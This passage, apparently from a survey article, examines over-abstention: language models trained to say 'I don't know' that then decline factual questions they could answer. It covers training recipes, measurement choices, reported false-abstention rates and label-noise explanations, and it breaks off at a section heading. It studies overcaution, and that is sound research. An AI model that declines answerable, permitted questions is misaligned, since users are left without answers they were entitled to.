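# Over-abstention after language models are trained to say "I don't know"

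## How models are trained to say "I don't know", and how false abstentions are counted

Large language models answer factual questions by generating likely text, and they usually give an answer whether or not they know it. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. A common remedy is to train the model further to reply "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong. Declining to answer on the stated ground of not knowing is called abstention. It differs from a safety refusal, where a model declines because a request looks harmful.

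Training models to abstain also tends to make them decline questions that they could have answered correctly. Each such refusal is a false abstention, and a rise in their frequency after training is over-abstention (some papers call it over-refusal or over-conservativeness). Researchers disagree about what causes over-abstention and how to fix it. Proposals include correcting the labels in the training data, changing the reward used in training, keeping abstention out of training altogether, and replacing refusals with graded answers. Any comparison of these proposals depends on how each study builds its training data and which questions it treats as ones the model could have answered.

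### The basic recipe

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, describe a typical version of the training. They started with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, and TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. They asked the model each question ten times, closed-book, meaning it had to answer from memory without seeing any documents. A program marked a response correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. This crude check matches human graders' judgments on TriviaQA about 90% of the time.

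If the share of correct responses to a question reached a chosen threshold, the researchers used one of the model's own correct responses as the target answer. Otherwise, the target was a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". They then fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on these pairs of questions and targets. The known/unknown label determines whether a question keeps its answer or gets "I don't know".

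This procedure is called refusal-aware tuning, a name that goes back to *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) tests it, citing its "broad adoption". Some studies label a question from a single response, which makes the label noisy, while others sample many responses. For known questions, *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) keeps the dataset's answer instead of using one the model wrote.

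Cheng and colleagues put their labelled questions to use in several ways, and most later work relies on one of three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model a question with its target answer and adjusts the model so that the target becomes more likely.
- **Preference optimization** uses pairs of responses to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For a known question, the correct answer is preferable to "I don't know"; for an unknown question, "I don't know" is preferable to the model's wrong answer.
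- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more frequent. For abstention the score is often a ternary reward, with separate values for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

### Which questions count as answerable

Some questions have no answer that anyone could give, such as who wrote a novel that does not exist. Others have answers that a particular model never learned, such as the name of a small town's mayor in 1974. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats the first kind as a problem with the query and the second as a limit of the model's knowledge. Another survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), similarly separates what is unknown to humanity from what is only missing from one model.

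A model cannot falsely abstain on a question that nobody can answer, so a model that declined everything would get full marks on a test made up only of such questions. Cheng and colleagues included one such test, with 8,857 questions about artificial entities, but they paired it with ordinary trivia questions, on which excessive caution would show.

For questions that have answers, whether a question counts as "answerable" depends on the model, how researchers sample its responses, and what share of those responses must be correct. Cheng and colleagues by default counted a question as known only if all ten responses were correct. By that standard, 45% of the TriviaQA test questions counted as known for Llama-2-7b-chat. A question the model got right nine times in ten counted as unknown, so declining to answer it counted as a correct abstention. With a threshold of 0.9, the same reply would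 count as a false abstention.

A model may answer a question correctly in one phrasing and fail in another, which complicates the count of false abstentions. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as known if at least one phrasing produces the correct answer with a probability above a set threshold. A stricter definition that required success under every phrasing tested would reclassify some false abstentions as correct.

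The number of false abstentions also depends on which sources a model may use. In the *DeclineCraft* (2026) benchmark, models receive retrieved text with each question, and an abstention counts as correct only when neither the text nor the model's own knowledge can supply the answer. Nine model configurations declined 33% to 78% of the answerable questions when a prompt from an earlier benchmark restricted them to the text, but only 5% to 19% when a different prompt let them use their own knowledge. Retrieval had found the right passage for only 46% of these questions, so a model that followed the text-only prompt had to decline many of them even if it knew the answers.

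Some studies classify questions as answerable or unanswerable without testing the model's knowledge. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, treat questions about real entities as answerable and matching questions about fictional ones as unanswerable. This is quick and keeps the two sets closely comparable. However, the four-billion-parameter model they mainly study will not know every fact about every real entity, and when it abstains because it doesn't know the answer, that abstention is wrongly counted as false.

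### Making the model answer

The forced-answer test is a more direct way to find out whether a model could have answered a question, because it makes the model try. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, run it in two passes. They first let the model answer or decline as it would in normal use. They then ask the declined questions again, with instructions that don't allow declining, and grade the responses.

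Researchers can also count false abstentions by forcing the model to answer. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) suppressed the opening words of an abstention, so that the model had to attempt every task. On one mixed set of tasks, the model failed 86% of the tasks it had previously declined, compared with 58% of all tasks, so its abstentions were far from random. It still solved the other 14% of the tasks it had declined.

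A single forced answer may be right or wrong by chance. To guard against this, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, draw 256 forced answers per question. They certify a question as answerable only if a conservative estimate of the success rate (the lower 95% confidence bound) clears their threshold. This takes a lot of compute, but it leaves little doubt that the questions that pass are answerable.

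The number of false abstentions also depends on which version of the model is used to test what it knows. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) compares each response with the one the model gave before tuning, and counts a false abstention when a correct answer has changed to "I don't know". This count may include questions that the tuned model can no longer answer, because fine-tuning sometimes damages existing abilities. Forcing the tuned model to answer would exclude those cases, but it would also leave out part of the harm done by training.

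Over-abstention is an increase in abstentions on answerable questions, so abstention needs to be measured before training as well as after. Che and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, before any abstention training, answered only 51% of its answerable questions when it had the option to abstain, against 91% without that option. A researcher who tested only the trained model would wrongly attribute all of its abstentions on answerable questions to training.

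### A worked count

Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions. Before tuning, it attempts them all, getting those 600 right and the other 400 wrong. After tuning, its hypothetical results are as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 450 | 30 | 120 | 600 |
| Other questions | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| All questions | 450 | 130 | 420 | 1,000 |

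The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, here 120 out of 600, or 20%. Coverage is the share of all questions that it attempts, here 580 out of 1,000, or 58%. Accuracy on attempted questions is 450 out of 580, or about 78%, up from 60% before tuning, but the number of correct answers has fallen from 600 to 450. Of the 150 lost answers, 120 are false abstentions and 30 are new errors on answerable questions.

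Accuracy on attempted questions, which Zhang and colleagues reported for refusal-aware tuning, does not measure this loss, because it leaves out every question the model declines, including those it could have answered. Suppose another tuned model attempts half as many questions of each kind and gets 225 right and 65 wrong. Its accuracy on attempted questions is the same 78%, but it declines 360 of the 600 answerable questions, a false-abstention rate of 60%.

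The same divergence appears in real models. Pan and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, changing only the instructions to make the models more or less willing to decline. From the least to the most cautious setting, accuracy on attempted questions rose by an average of 49% of its mean, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 80% of its mean. The experiment involved no training, so the result concerns the measure rather than the effect of tuning.

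The rate of correct abstentions is also misleading on its own. In the example, the tuned model abstains on 300 of the 400 questions it cannot answer (75%), but it could reach 100% by never answering. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports a real case, from a model that answers questions about images. With a detector set at its default threshold, the system abstained correctly 92% of the time but lost 298 answers that had been correct. Using the same detector more cautiously lowered correct abstentions to 74% and lost only 8 correct answers.

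Even studies that report false abstentions may divide them by different totals. Cheng and colleagues express them as a share of all questions, which would give 12% in the example. Wen and colleagues' over-conservativeness score has the same form as the false-abstention rate, but they sort questions by a human judgement of whether a model should abstain. If annotators judged all 1,000 questions fit to answer, the score would be 42%, because the 300 sound abstentions would also count as errors. AbstentionBench, a test suite for abstention, uses precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted (300 out of 420 here, or 71%), and a composite score that includes precision. Itai and colleagues note that it gives no direct rate of false abstentions.

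### When declining is the better choice

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, the error penalty. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 1/2 at λ = 1 and about 0.82 at λ = 4.5. Abstaining when *p* is below this threshold may be deliberate policy rather than an error.

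If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, it should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and decline when the penalty is 4.5. A study that sets the threshold for "answerable" at 50% accuracy would still count the second decision as a false abstention. Che and colleagues avoid this mismatch by setting their threshold at the break-even point, where answering and declining have the same expected score.

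Most tests don't state the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating it in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. Without a stated penalty, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right. In the invented example, for instance, the untuned model scores 600 − 400λ and the tuned one 450 − 130λ, so the tuned model scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.56, despite its 120 false abstentions. Answering those questions correctly would raise its score at any penalty.

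How strongly a result suggests over-abstention depends on the error penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models under different penalties and gave the mathematics problems each one declined to a sister model trained with no penalty. The sister model solved 33.6% of the problems declined at λ = 1 and 75.2% of those declined at λ = 10, compared with 88.5% of all problems. Although the rate at λ = 10 is high, a model with a 75% chance of solving each declined problem would have been right to decline them all, because the break-even point at that penalty is about 0.91. The average cannot show whether each problem had that chance, because it may combine problems the model would almost always solve with others it would almost always fail.

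## How often tuned models decline questions they can answer

Two early studies of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, measured false abstention directly. In one, a tuned model declined 43% of the questions that its untuned version had answered correctly in all ten attempts. In the other, tuned models declined between 10% and 16% of the trivia questions that the untuned model had answered correctly. The models are now old, but both studies report enough detail to show what affects the rate. The evidence on more recent released models is less direct, because some widely cited measures don't check whether a model could have answered the questions it declined.

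### Four outcomes for each question

Cheng and colleagues, whose recipe for refusal-aware tuning appears in the previous section, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 78,899 TriviaQA questions and tested it on another 11,313. By default, they counted a question as known only if all ten sampled responses were correct, and 45.05% of the test questions qualified. They sorted the tuned model's responses into four "knowledge quadrants". After supervised fine-tuning, each quadrant's share of all test questions was as follows.

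| Quadrant | What the model did | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Answered correctly | 28.57% |
| Known unknowns | Declined a question labelled unknown | 46.19% |
| Unknown knowns | Declined a question labelled known | 19.24% |
| Unknown unknowns | Answered wrongly | 6.00% |

The model falsely abstained on 43% of the questions labelled known (the unknown knowns were 19.24% of all questions, and 45.05% were labelled known). But it became much more reliable when it did answer, getting 83% right of the roughly 35% of questions it attempted.

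The quadrants don't match the labels exactly, because any correct answer counts as a known known, even if the question was labelled "unknown". The known questions that the tuned model attempted made up 25.81% of all questions (45.05% minus 19.24%), but it answered 28.57% of all questions correctly. At least 2.76% must therefore have been questions labelled unknown. The model attempted 8.76% of all questions with that label, so it got at least three in ten of those right. The 43% excludes these questions because it covers only the ones the untuned model answered most reliably.

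### Prompting, supervised tuning and preference training

Cheng and colleagues compared supervised tuning with several alternatives. The simplest used no training, only an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model did not know the answer. For direct preference optimization (DPO), the researchers started from a model already tuned on half of the data. For best-of-ten sampling, they trained a separate reward model on preference pairs and used it to pick one of ten candidate responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, trained the answering model to give responses that the reward model scored highly.

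They tested every version on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches), and ALCUNA, the set about artificial entities, where the right response is always to abstain. Only 24.65% of the Natural Questions items counted as known. "Truthful" in the table is the researchers' term for correct answers plus correct abstentions, and all figures are percentages of all questions in the set.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: correct abstentions | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: correct answers | Natural Questions: truthful | ALCUNA: correct abstentions |
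|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 61.47 | 91.67 |
| Supervised tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 69.92 | 98.01 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 66.51 | 98.08 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 67.95 | 98.32 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 65.21 | 92.66 |

Supervised tuning lowered the share of correct answers by almost nine points compared with prompting. DPO raised it to slightly above the prompting level, and the researchers report that DPO reduced false abstentions. However, the DPO model also attempted 30% of the questions labelled unknown, compared with 16% for the supervised model.

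DPO's effect on the truthful rate, compared with supervised tuning, depended on the questions. On TriviaQA, where nearly half of the questions were known, DPO raised the rate by about three points. On Natural Questions, where three-quarters were unknown, it lowered the rate by about three points, even though the number of correct answers rose. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference optimization encouraging the model to answer more. The truthful rate treats a wrong answer and a false abstention as equally bad, so a user who minds wrong answers more would rate supervised tuning more highly.

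Supervised tuning and DPO differ by almost eleven points in correct answers on TriviaQA, but both score 98% on ALCUNA, so the ALCUNA results are no basis for choosing between them.

The program recognised abstentions by looking for the fixed refusal sentence, which a model trained with DPO alone sometimes failed to reproduce. That model's truthful rate was 66.14%. Adding the supervised training objective with a weight of 0.01 raised the rate to 77.89%. Some of this gain may come from the program recognising more refusals, rather than from the model refusing the right questions more often.

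### Thresholds, model size and borrowed labels

Cheng and colleagues repeated the supervised training with thresholds from 0.1, where one correct response in ten is enough, to 1.0, the ten-out-of-ten rule. As the threshold rose, more training questions had "I don't know" as their target answer, and the tuned model gave fewer correct answers and more correct abstentions.

The truthful rate also rose, and the researchers conclude that raising the threshold makes the model more truthful but less helpful. But part of the gain in truthfulness may come from the scoring. If the test labels use the same threshold as the training labels, raising it relabels some borderline questions as unknown, so declining them counts as correct. The fall in correct answers is easier to interpret because the threshold doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

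They also trained one model on all ten sets of labels at once, plus a set in which every target was a refusal. Each question came with a "confidence level" indicating which set of labels to follow, so a user could make the model more or less cautious by changing a number in the prompt. At the strictest setting, this model answered 27.36% of TriviaQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary supervised model, but its truthful rate was about one point higher.

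Larger models declined fewer of the questions they could answer. With supervised tuning, false abstentions made up 19.24% of all questions for the 7-billion-parameter model, 17.45% for the 13-billion model and 10.78% for the 70-billion model. Larger models also know more answers, so it is fairer to compare the share of known questions each model declined. Dividing false abstentions by the sum of false abstentions and correct answers puts that share at roughly 40%, 34% and 16%. The exact figure for the smallest model is 43%.

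The 70-billion-parameter model's lower rate may be partly due to how the researchers chose which version to keep. For the smaller models, they kept the version from the training epoch that did best on validation data. For the largest, they used the final epoch instead, because the version with the lowest validation loss "tended to erroneously reject numerous Ik questions", meaning known ones.

A refusal from a larger model was no better a sign that the model lacked the answer. About 29% of the 7-billion-parameter model's abstentions were false, compared with 30% for the 13-billion model and 32% for the 70-billion model. The 70-billion model had a harder task because it knew the answers to more of the questions, so declining at random would have produced a higher share of false abstentions.

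False abstentions increased most when Llama-2-7b-chat was trained on labels made for other models. With labels based on which questions Mistral-7B could answer, they rose to 27.68% of all questions, or 61% of those Llama 2 could answer. With labels made for Baichuan2-7B, they rose to 36.37%, or 81% of those Llama 2 could answer. The labels no longer matched the questions Llama 2 could answer, and they also contained more "I don't know" targets, so two things changed at once. Cheng and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the larger number of these targets, but they take the overall loss of truthfulness as evidence that each model needs its own labels.

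### Measuring against the model's earlier answers

Yang and colleagues worked mainly with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and trained it on only 8,000 TriviaQA questions. They counted a question as answerable if the untuned model's single most likely response was correct. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of those questions that the tuned model declines, which makes it a false-abstention rate under that definition. Their prudence score measures the benefit of tuning. It is the share of questions that the tuned model declines among those that the untuned model failed and the tuned model still can't answer correctly.

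They tried four kinds of training data, each based on ten sampled responses per question:

- Threshold labels gave a question its answer if at least one response in ten was correct, and "I don't know" otherwise.
- Two further versions used the same labels but added a statement of confidence to each answer, in numbers or in words.
- The last version turned every sampled response into a separate training example, keeping the correct ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know".

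Besides TriviaQA, the tests used 5,325 unambiguous questions from Natural Questions and 1,000 easy questions that the untuned model had written and could answer. In the table, P is prudence and O is over-conservativeness, both in percent.

| Method | TriviaQA: P | TriviaQA: O | Natural Questions: P | Natural Questions: O | Self-written questions: O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
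| Threshold labels | 47.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Confidence in numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 47.3 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 51.1 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Every response as an example | 67.7 | 15.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 | 9.4 |

The measured increase in over-abstention depends on the baseline. The untuned model never abstained on an answerable question unless it was told it could decline, so every figure in the O columns is an increase from zero. When told it could decline, the untuned model abstained on 12.5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer. Compared with this second baseline, three of the four kinds of training slightly reduced false abstention on TriviaQA and made the model much better at declining questions it did not know the answer to.

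On the other two sets, all four tuned models declined more answerable questions than the prompted baseline did. On Natural Questions, the most prudent tuned model declined nearly five times as many. The self-written questions show over-abstention most clearly because the model had produced both the questions and the answers, yet the tuned models still declined between 3.6% and 9.4% of them.

The choice of baseline can matter even more with newer models. The Qwen2.5-7B model in the previous section, for example, already declined many answerable questions before abstention training.

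Yang and colleagues' method of detecting abstentions may have slightly inflated their rates. Their program counted a response as an abstention if it contained the word "however" or a phrase such as "I apologize" or "not familiar with", even if the response also gave the right answer. The researchers noticed such mixed responses and describe them as uncommon.

They also checked whether tuning had made the model less helpful in general, using 1,320 requests for summaries, creative writing, advice and similar tasks. GPT-4 rated the untuned model 8.62 out of 10 and two of the tuned models 8.61 and 8.56. These scores suggest that tuning did little harm to general helpfulness, but they provide little evidence about false abstention because the tasks deliberately exclude factual question answering.

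### Released models that can decline

Companies rarely publish enough about their training to isolate the effect of abstention training on a released model, but researchers can still measure how often the model declines questions it could answer. Pan and colleagues did most of what this requires by giving 16 models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA in their two-pass test, which makes models answer the questions they first declined.

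The study proposes a measure called the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A model would score 1 if it always declined harder questions more readily than easier ones, and 0 if it declined at random. Scores on SimpleQA ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted its score well, and the company that made it was a better predictor.

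The index describes how well a model chooses which questions to decline, not how many it declines, so it is not a false-abstention rate. However, the published figures allow a rough estimate of one. Let *r* be the share of questions that the model declines, *c* the share it answers correctly when it may decline, and *a* the share it would answer correctly if forced to answer everything. The statistical model behind the index links them by

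*c* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*), Φ⁻¹(*a*); ρ), with ρ = 2 sin(π × RI / 6).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ₂ is the joint distribution function of two normal variables with correlation ρ, and RI is the Refusal Index. Solving for *a* gives the forced-answer accuracy, and the false-abstention rate is (*a* − *c*)/*a*. The table shows the results for three models. The last two columns are estimates calculated from rounded published numbers.

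| Model | Declined | Correct | Refusal Index | Estimated accuracy if forced | Estimated false-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 0.28 | 35% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50% | 16% | 0.42 | 22% | about a quarter |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 0.52 | 26% | about two-thirds |

Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best of the 16 models at choosing which questions to decline, but it declined nearly all of them, so it also declined most of the ones it could have answered. GPT-4.1 chose less well but rarely declined a question it could have answered, because it hardly ever declined at all.

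The two-thirds rate may reflect sensible behaviour on SimpleQA, which is deliberately hard. On these estimates, forcing Claude Sonnet 4 to answer would have added about 17 correct answers and 68 wrong ones for every 100 questions in the test. That would have lowered its score at any penalty above 0.25 points per wrong answer.

The prompts also influenced these rates. Pan and colleagues told the models that they could return "UNANSWERED" when unsure, and some prompts included worked examples of this. The same models may refuse far less often without that instruction.

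### When models answer questions they should decline

Other tests find the opposite failure more often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out information the model would need, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. The benchmark also counts asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise as abstention.

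On average across the datasets, the models abstained on 43% to 71% of the questions they should have declined, depending on the model. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, and they conclude that models "rarely over-abstain". That is probably fair for the questions they used, but precision depends heavily on the share of questions that call for abstention. For example, a model might abstain on 60% of the questions that call for it, with a precision of 0.95. If 500 of 1,000 questions call for abstention, the model wrongly abstains on about 16 of the 500 answerable ones, or 3%. If 900 call for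 abstention, it wrongly abstains on about 28 of the 100 answerable ones, or 28%.

The labels in AbstentionBench also don't depend on what the tested model knows. A well-posed question about an obscure fact counts as answerable even if the model never learned the fact, and most of the questions that call for abstention are ones nobody could answer as written. So the benchmark mostly tests whether models detect defective questions, and a model could do badly at that while being too cautious about ordinary trivia, or the reverse. The models it covers, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old.

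The researchers also compared the versions of Tülu 3 released after each stage of training with the Llama 3.1 model they were trained from. For most kinds of question, the early stages made the models abstain more often when they should. On questions about recent events, however, precision fell, meaning that a larger share of the abstentions were unwarranted. A system prompt describing when to abstain also made models abstain more often when they should, but without a significant loss of precision.

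### Why a low "hallucination rate" can hide false abstentions

The latest figures on abstention come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of closed-book questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, lists a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

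The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The benchmark's original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), defines it as the proportion of wrong guesses "when the model does not know the answer", which treats every abstention as a case of not knowing. The test never makes the model answer the questions it declined, so it cannot distinguish warranted abstentions from false ones.

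False abstentions even improve the hallucination rate. In the worked count in the previous section, the tuned model gave 130 wrong answers and declined 420 questions, 120 of which it could have answered. Its hallucination rate is 130 out of the 550 questions it got wrong or declined, or 24%. If it had answered those 120 questions correctly and changed nothing else, it would be a strictly better model, but its hallucination rate would rise to 130 out of 430, or 30%.

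A model can also get a very low rate by declining almost everything. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The company also publishes accuracy and a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. These help, but they don't show whether a model declines questions it can answer. The description of the net score implies that it is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% correspond to about 59% correct, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% correct and a net score of 46, gave about 22% wrong answers and declined or partly answered only 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon may be able to answer fewer questions than Claude Fable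 5.1, or it may be able to answer as many but decline some of them. Only a second run in which the models must answer every question could distinguish these explanations.

Comparing a model with its predecessor leaves the same uncertainty. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell without a loss of accuracy, "unlike some models", which makes a large increase in false abstentions less likely. But GPT-6 Astra may also know more than its predecessor, and correct answers from that new knowledge could have offset those lost to caution.

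### Comparing the rates

Averaging the published rates into a single estimate would be a mistake, because they differ widely even for the same model and question set. Two studies tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA questions. Cheng and colleagues' results give a rate of roughly 34%, while Yang and colleagues found 10% to 16%.

Their different definitions of "answerable" probably make the gap look smaller, so they don't explain it. Cheng and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right every time, which it should be least likely to decline. Their rate would probably have been higher still under the looser definition, because they trained the model to decline even questions it got right nine times in ten.

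The training data are a more likely cause. With the strict threshold, more than half of the questions counted as unknown for the 7-billion-parameter model. With the threshold of one in ten that Yang and colleagues used, about a quarter of the training questions counted as unknown for the 13-billion-parameter model. The study that found the higher rate also trained on almost ten times as many questions. The threshold sweep suggests that labels matter a good deal, but neither study varied the labels and the amount of training separately.

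Many papers report only accuracy before and after tuning, which is a poor substitute for a false-abstention rate because accuracy also falls when a model makes new mistakes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model without any "I don't know" targets, and it also lost about two points of accuracy on TriviaQA. Some studies of retrieval systems report the share of questions attempted, which does not separate false abstentions from warranted ones.

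Accuracy can also stay almost unchanged when a tuned model makes many false abstentions. The model that Yang and colleagues trained to state its confidence in words declined 10.68% of the TriviaQA questions that the untuned model had answered correctly, or nearly 8% of the whole test. Its accuracy was still 73.34%, against 73.71% for the untuned model, because it correctly answered other questions that the untuned model had missed, and because the researchers counted correct answers even in responses that also contained a phrase marking them as abstentions.

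## First view: the known/unknown labels are wrong

Some researchers think refusal-aware tuning is sound in principle but its labels are often wrong or contradictory. On this view, a model declines questions it can answer because its training data paired "I don't know" with questions it could answer, or with very similar ones. The remedy is to change which questions are paired with that response and keep the rest of the training method.

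Grading too few responses can produce wrong labels. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time. A researcher who grades a single response will label the question unknown 30% of the time. If the researcher grades ten responses and requires at least five to be correct, that risk falls to about 5%. More sampling doesn't help, however, if the threshold is too strict. Cheng and colleagues require all ten responses to be correct, so a question the model gets right 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of being labelled unknown, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

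### Labels from better and worse graders

Labels can also be wrong because the program that grades responses marks correct ones as incorrect. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) comes close to testing this directly by training Llama 3.2-3B three times with the same method, changing only the grader used to produce the labels. The graders were exact match, which accepts only the reference wording; ROUGE, which accepts responses that share enough words with the reference; and another language model, Gemma 3 12B. On one dataset, they agreed with a human annotator on 63%, 82% and 93% of responses, respectively.

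The researchers sampled five responses to each question and labelled it unknown only if all five were wrong. For unknown questions, they kept the dataset's answer and added an "I don't know" token after it. The tuned model therefore always answers but sometimes marks its answer as unreliable, so the method has a built-in forced-answer test. The table shows results for general questions (HaluEval), medical exam questions (MedQA) and science exam questions (SciQ).

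| Grader behind the labels | HaluEval: labelled unknown | HaluEval: false-abstention rate | MedQA: labelled unknown | MedQA: false-abstention rate | SciQ: labelled unknown | SciQ: false-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 67% | 25.4% | 88% | 49.3% | 40% | 19.0% |
| ROUGE | 50% | 14.5% | 80% | 37.7% | 26% | 11.0% |
| Language model | 48% | 11.4% | 67% | 21.6% | 14% | 3.7% |

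The new method, with its better grading, had far fewer false abstentions on all three datasets than R-Tuning, the standard recipe, whose rates were 50.2%, 75.3% and 44.4%. But the two methods also differed in other ways. For example, the new one gave more weight in training to questions the model already knew well.

Better grading also reduced the number of "I don't know" targets, so the models may just have learned to use the token less. Judging by the published figures, they did. When a language model produced the labels instead of exact matching, the share of wrong answers that the model flagged fell from about 73% to 56% on HaluEval, from 71% to 51% on MedQA and from 51% to 22% on SciQ. The share of flags that were warranted rose, for example from 62% to 78% on SciQ. But the same language model also graded the final test, which may have favoured the labels it produced.

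### Static and dynamic conflict

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (AAAI 2025) develops this view most fully. It attributes over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data and introduces CRaFT, a method that tries to remove both.

Static conflict occurs when two questions have opposite labels but the model represents them almost identically. For example, a model may know who wrote *Emma* but not who wrote *Belinda*. Training then pushes it to answer the first question and decline the second, and the push to decline may affect both.

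To measure static conflict, the researchers represent each question *i* by a vector *rᵢ*, taken from the model's last hidden layer. They then look for unknown questions that closely resemble a known one:

conflict rate = (number of unknown questions *i* with max cos(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*) > τ) / (number of unknown questions)

The maximum is over all known questions *j*, cos is cosine similarity, and τ is a chosen threshold. At τ = 0.97, the researchers report substantial conflict across several combinations of model and dataset.

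Correct labels can also produce a high conflict rate. If the model knows one author but not the other, both labels are correct, and the conflict arises because its representations barely distinguish the two questions. Removing such pairs makes the training data easier to learn from, but users will still ask both kinds of question.

Dynamic conflict occurs because fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer. A question that was unknown at the start may become answerable during training, while its target remains "I don't know". To find such questions, the researchers do a rehearsal run, in which they fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly almost every time, then retest it on the whole training set. Because the rehearsal data should contain nothing new to the model, they treat any change in which other questions it can answer as a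 natural effect of fine-tuning.

They tried this with Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Of the 5,175 questions on which the model's correctness started below 0.5, 69% improved. On TriviaQA, only 12% to 23% of the 42,457 questions on which the model was initially weak improved, depending on the size of the rehearsal set.

The 69% probably overstates how many questions became answerable, because it includes any improvement, however small. On MMLU, "correctness" is the probability that the model assigns to the right letter, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts. Of the 8,867 questions that started at 0.5 or above, only 13% improved. Rehearsal would produce the same pattern if it only made the model's probabilities less extreme, raising low ones and lowering high ones.

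Later work gives better evidence that a model's judgement of what it knows can become outdated. Fu, Wu and colleagues (*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned seven models on facts, without any "I don't know" targets. They asked each model whether it could answer each question and checked that judgement against whether it answered correctly. They scored the judgements by AUROC, the probability that the model is more confident about a question it can answer than about one it can't, where 0.5 is chance.

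Accuracy rose for all seven models, but AUROC fell for six. AUROC fell most in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.74 to 0.52, while its accuracy rose by 12 points. After the update, some models more often classified questions they would have got right as ones they couldn't answer, as expected under dynamic conflict. But larger Qwen models moved towards overconfidence. An outdated judgement can therefore cause either false abstentions or wrong answers.

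Fu and colleagues propose relabelling the questions as the model learns. They save several versions of the model during factual training, test which questions each version can answer, and train the judgement on all of those labels. This addresses dynamic conflict more directly than CRaFT, which uses one rehearsal run to predict which labels will become outdated. However, their experiment on the seven models measures yes-or-no judgements, not how often the models would abstain.

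### How CRaFT selects its training questions

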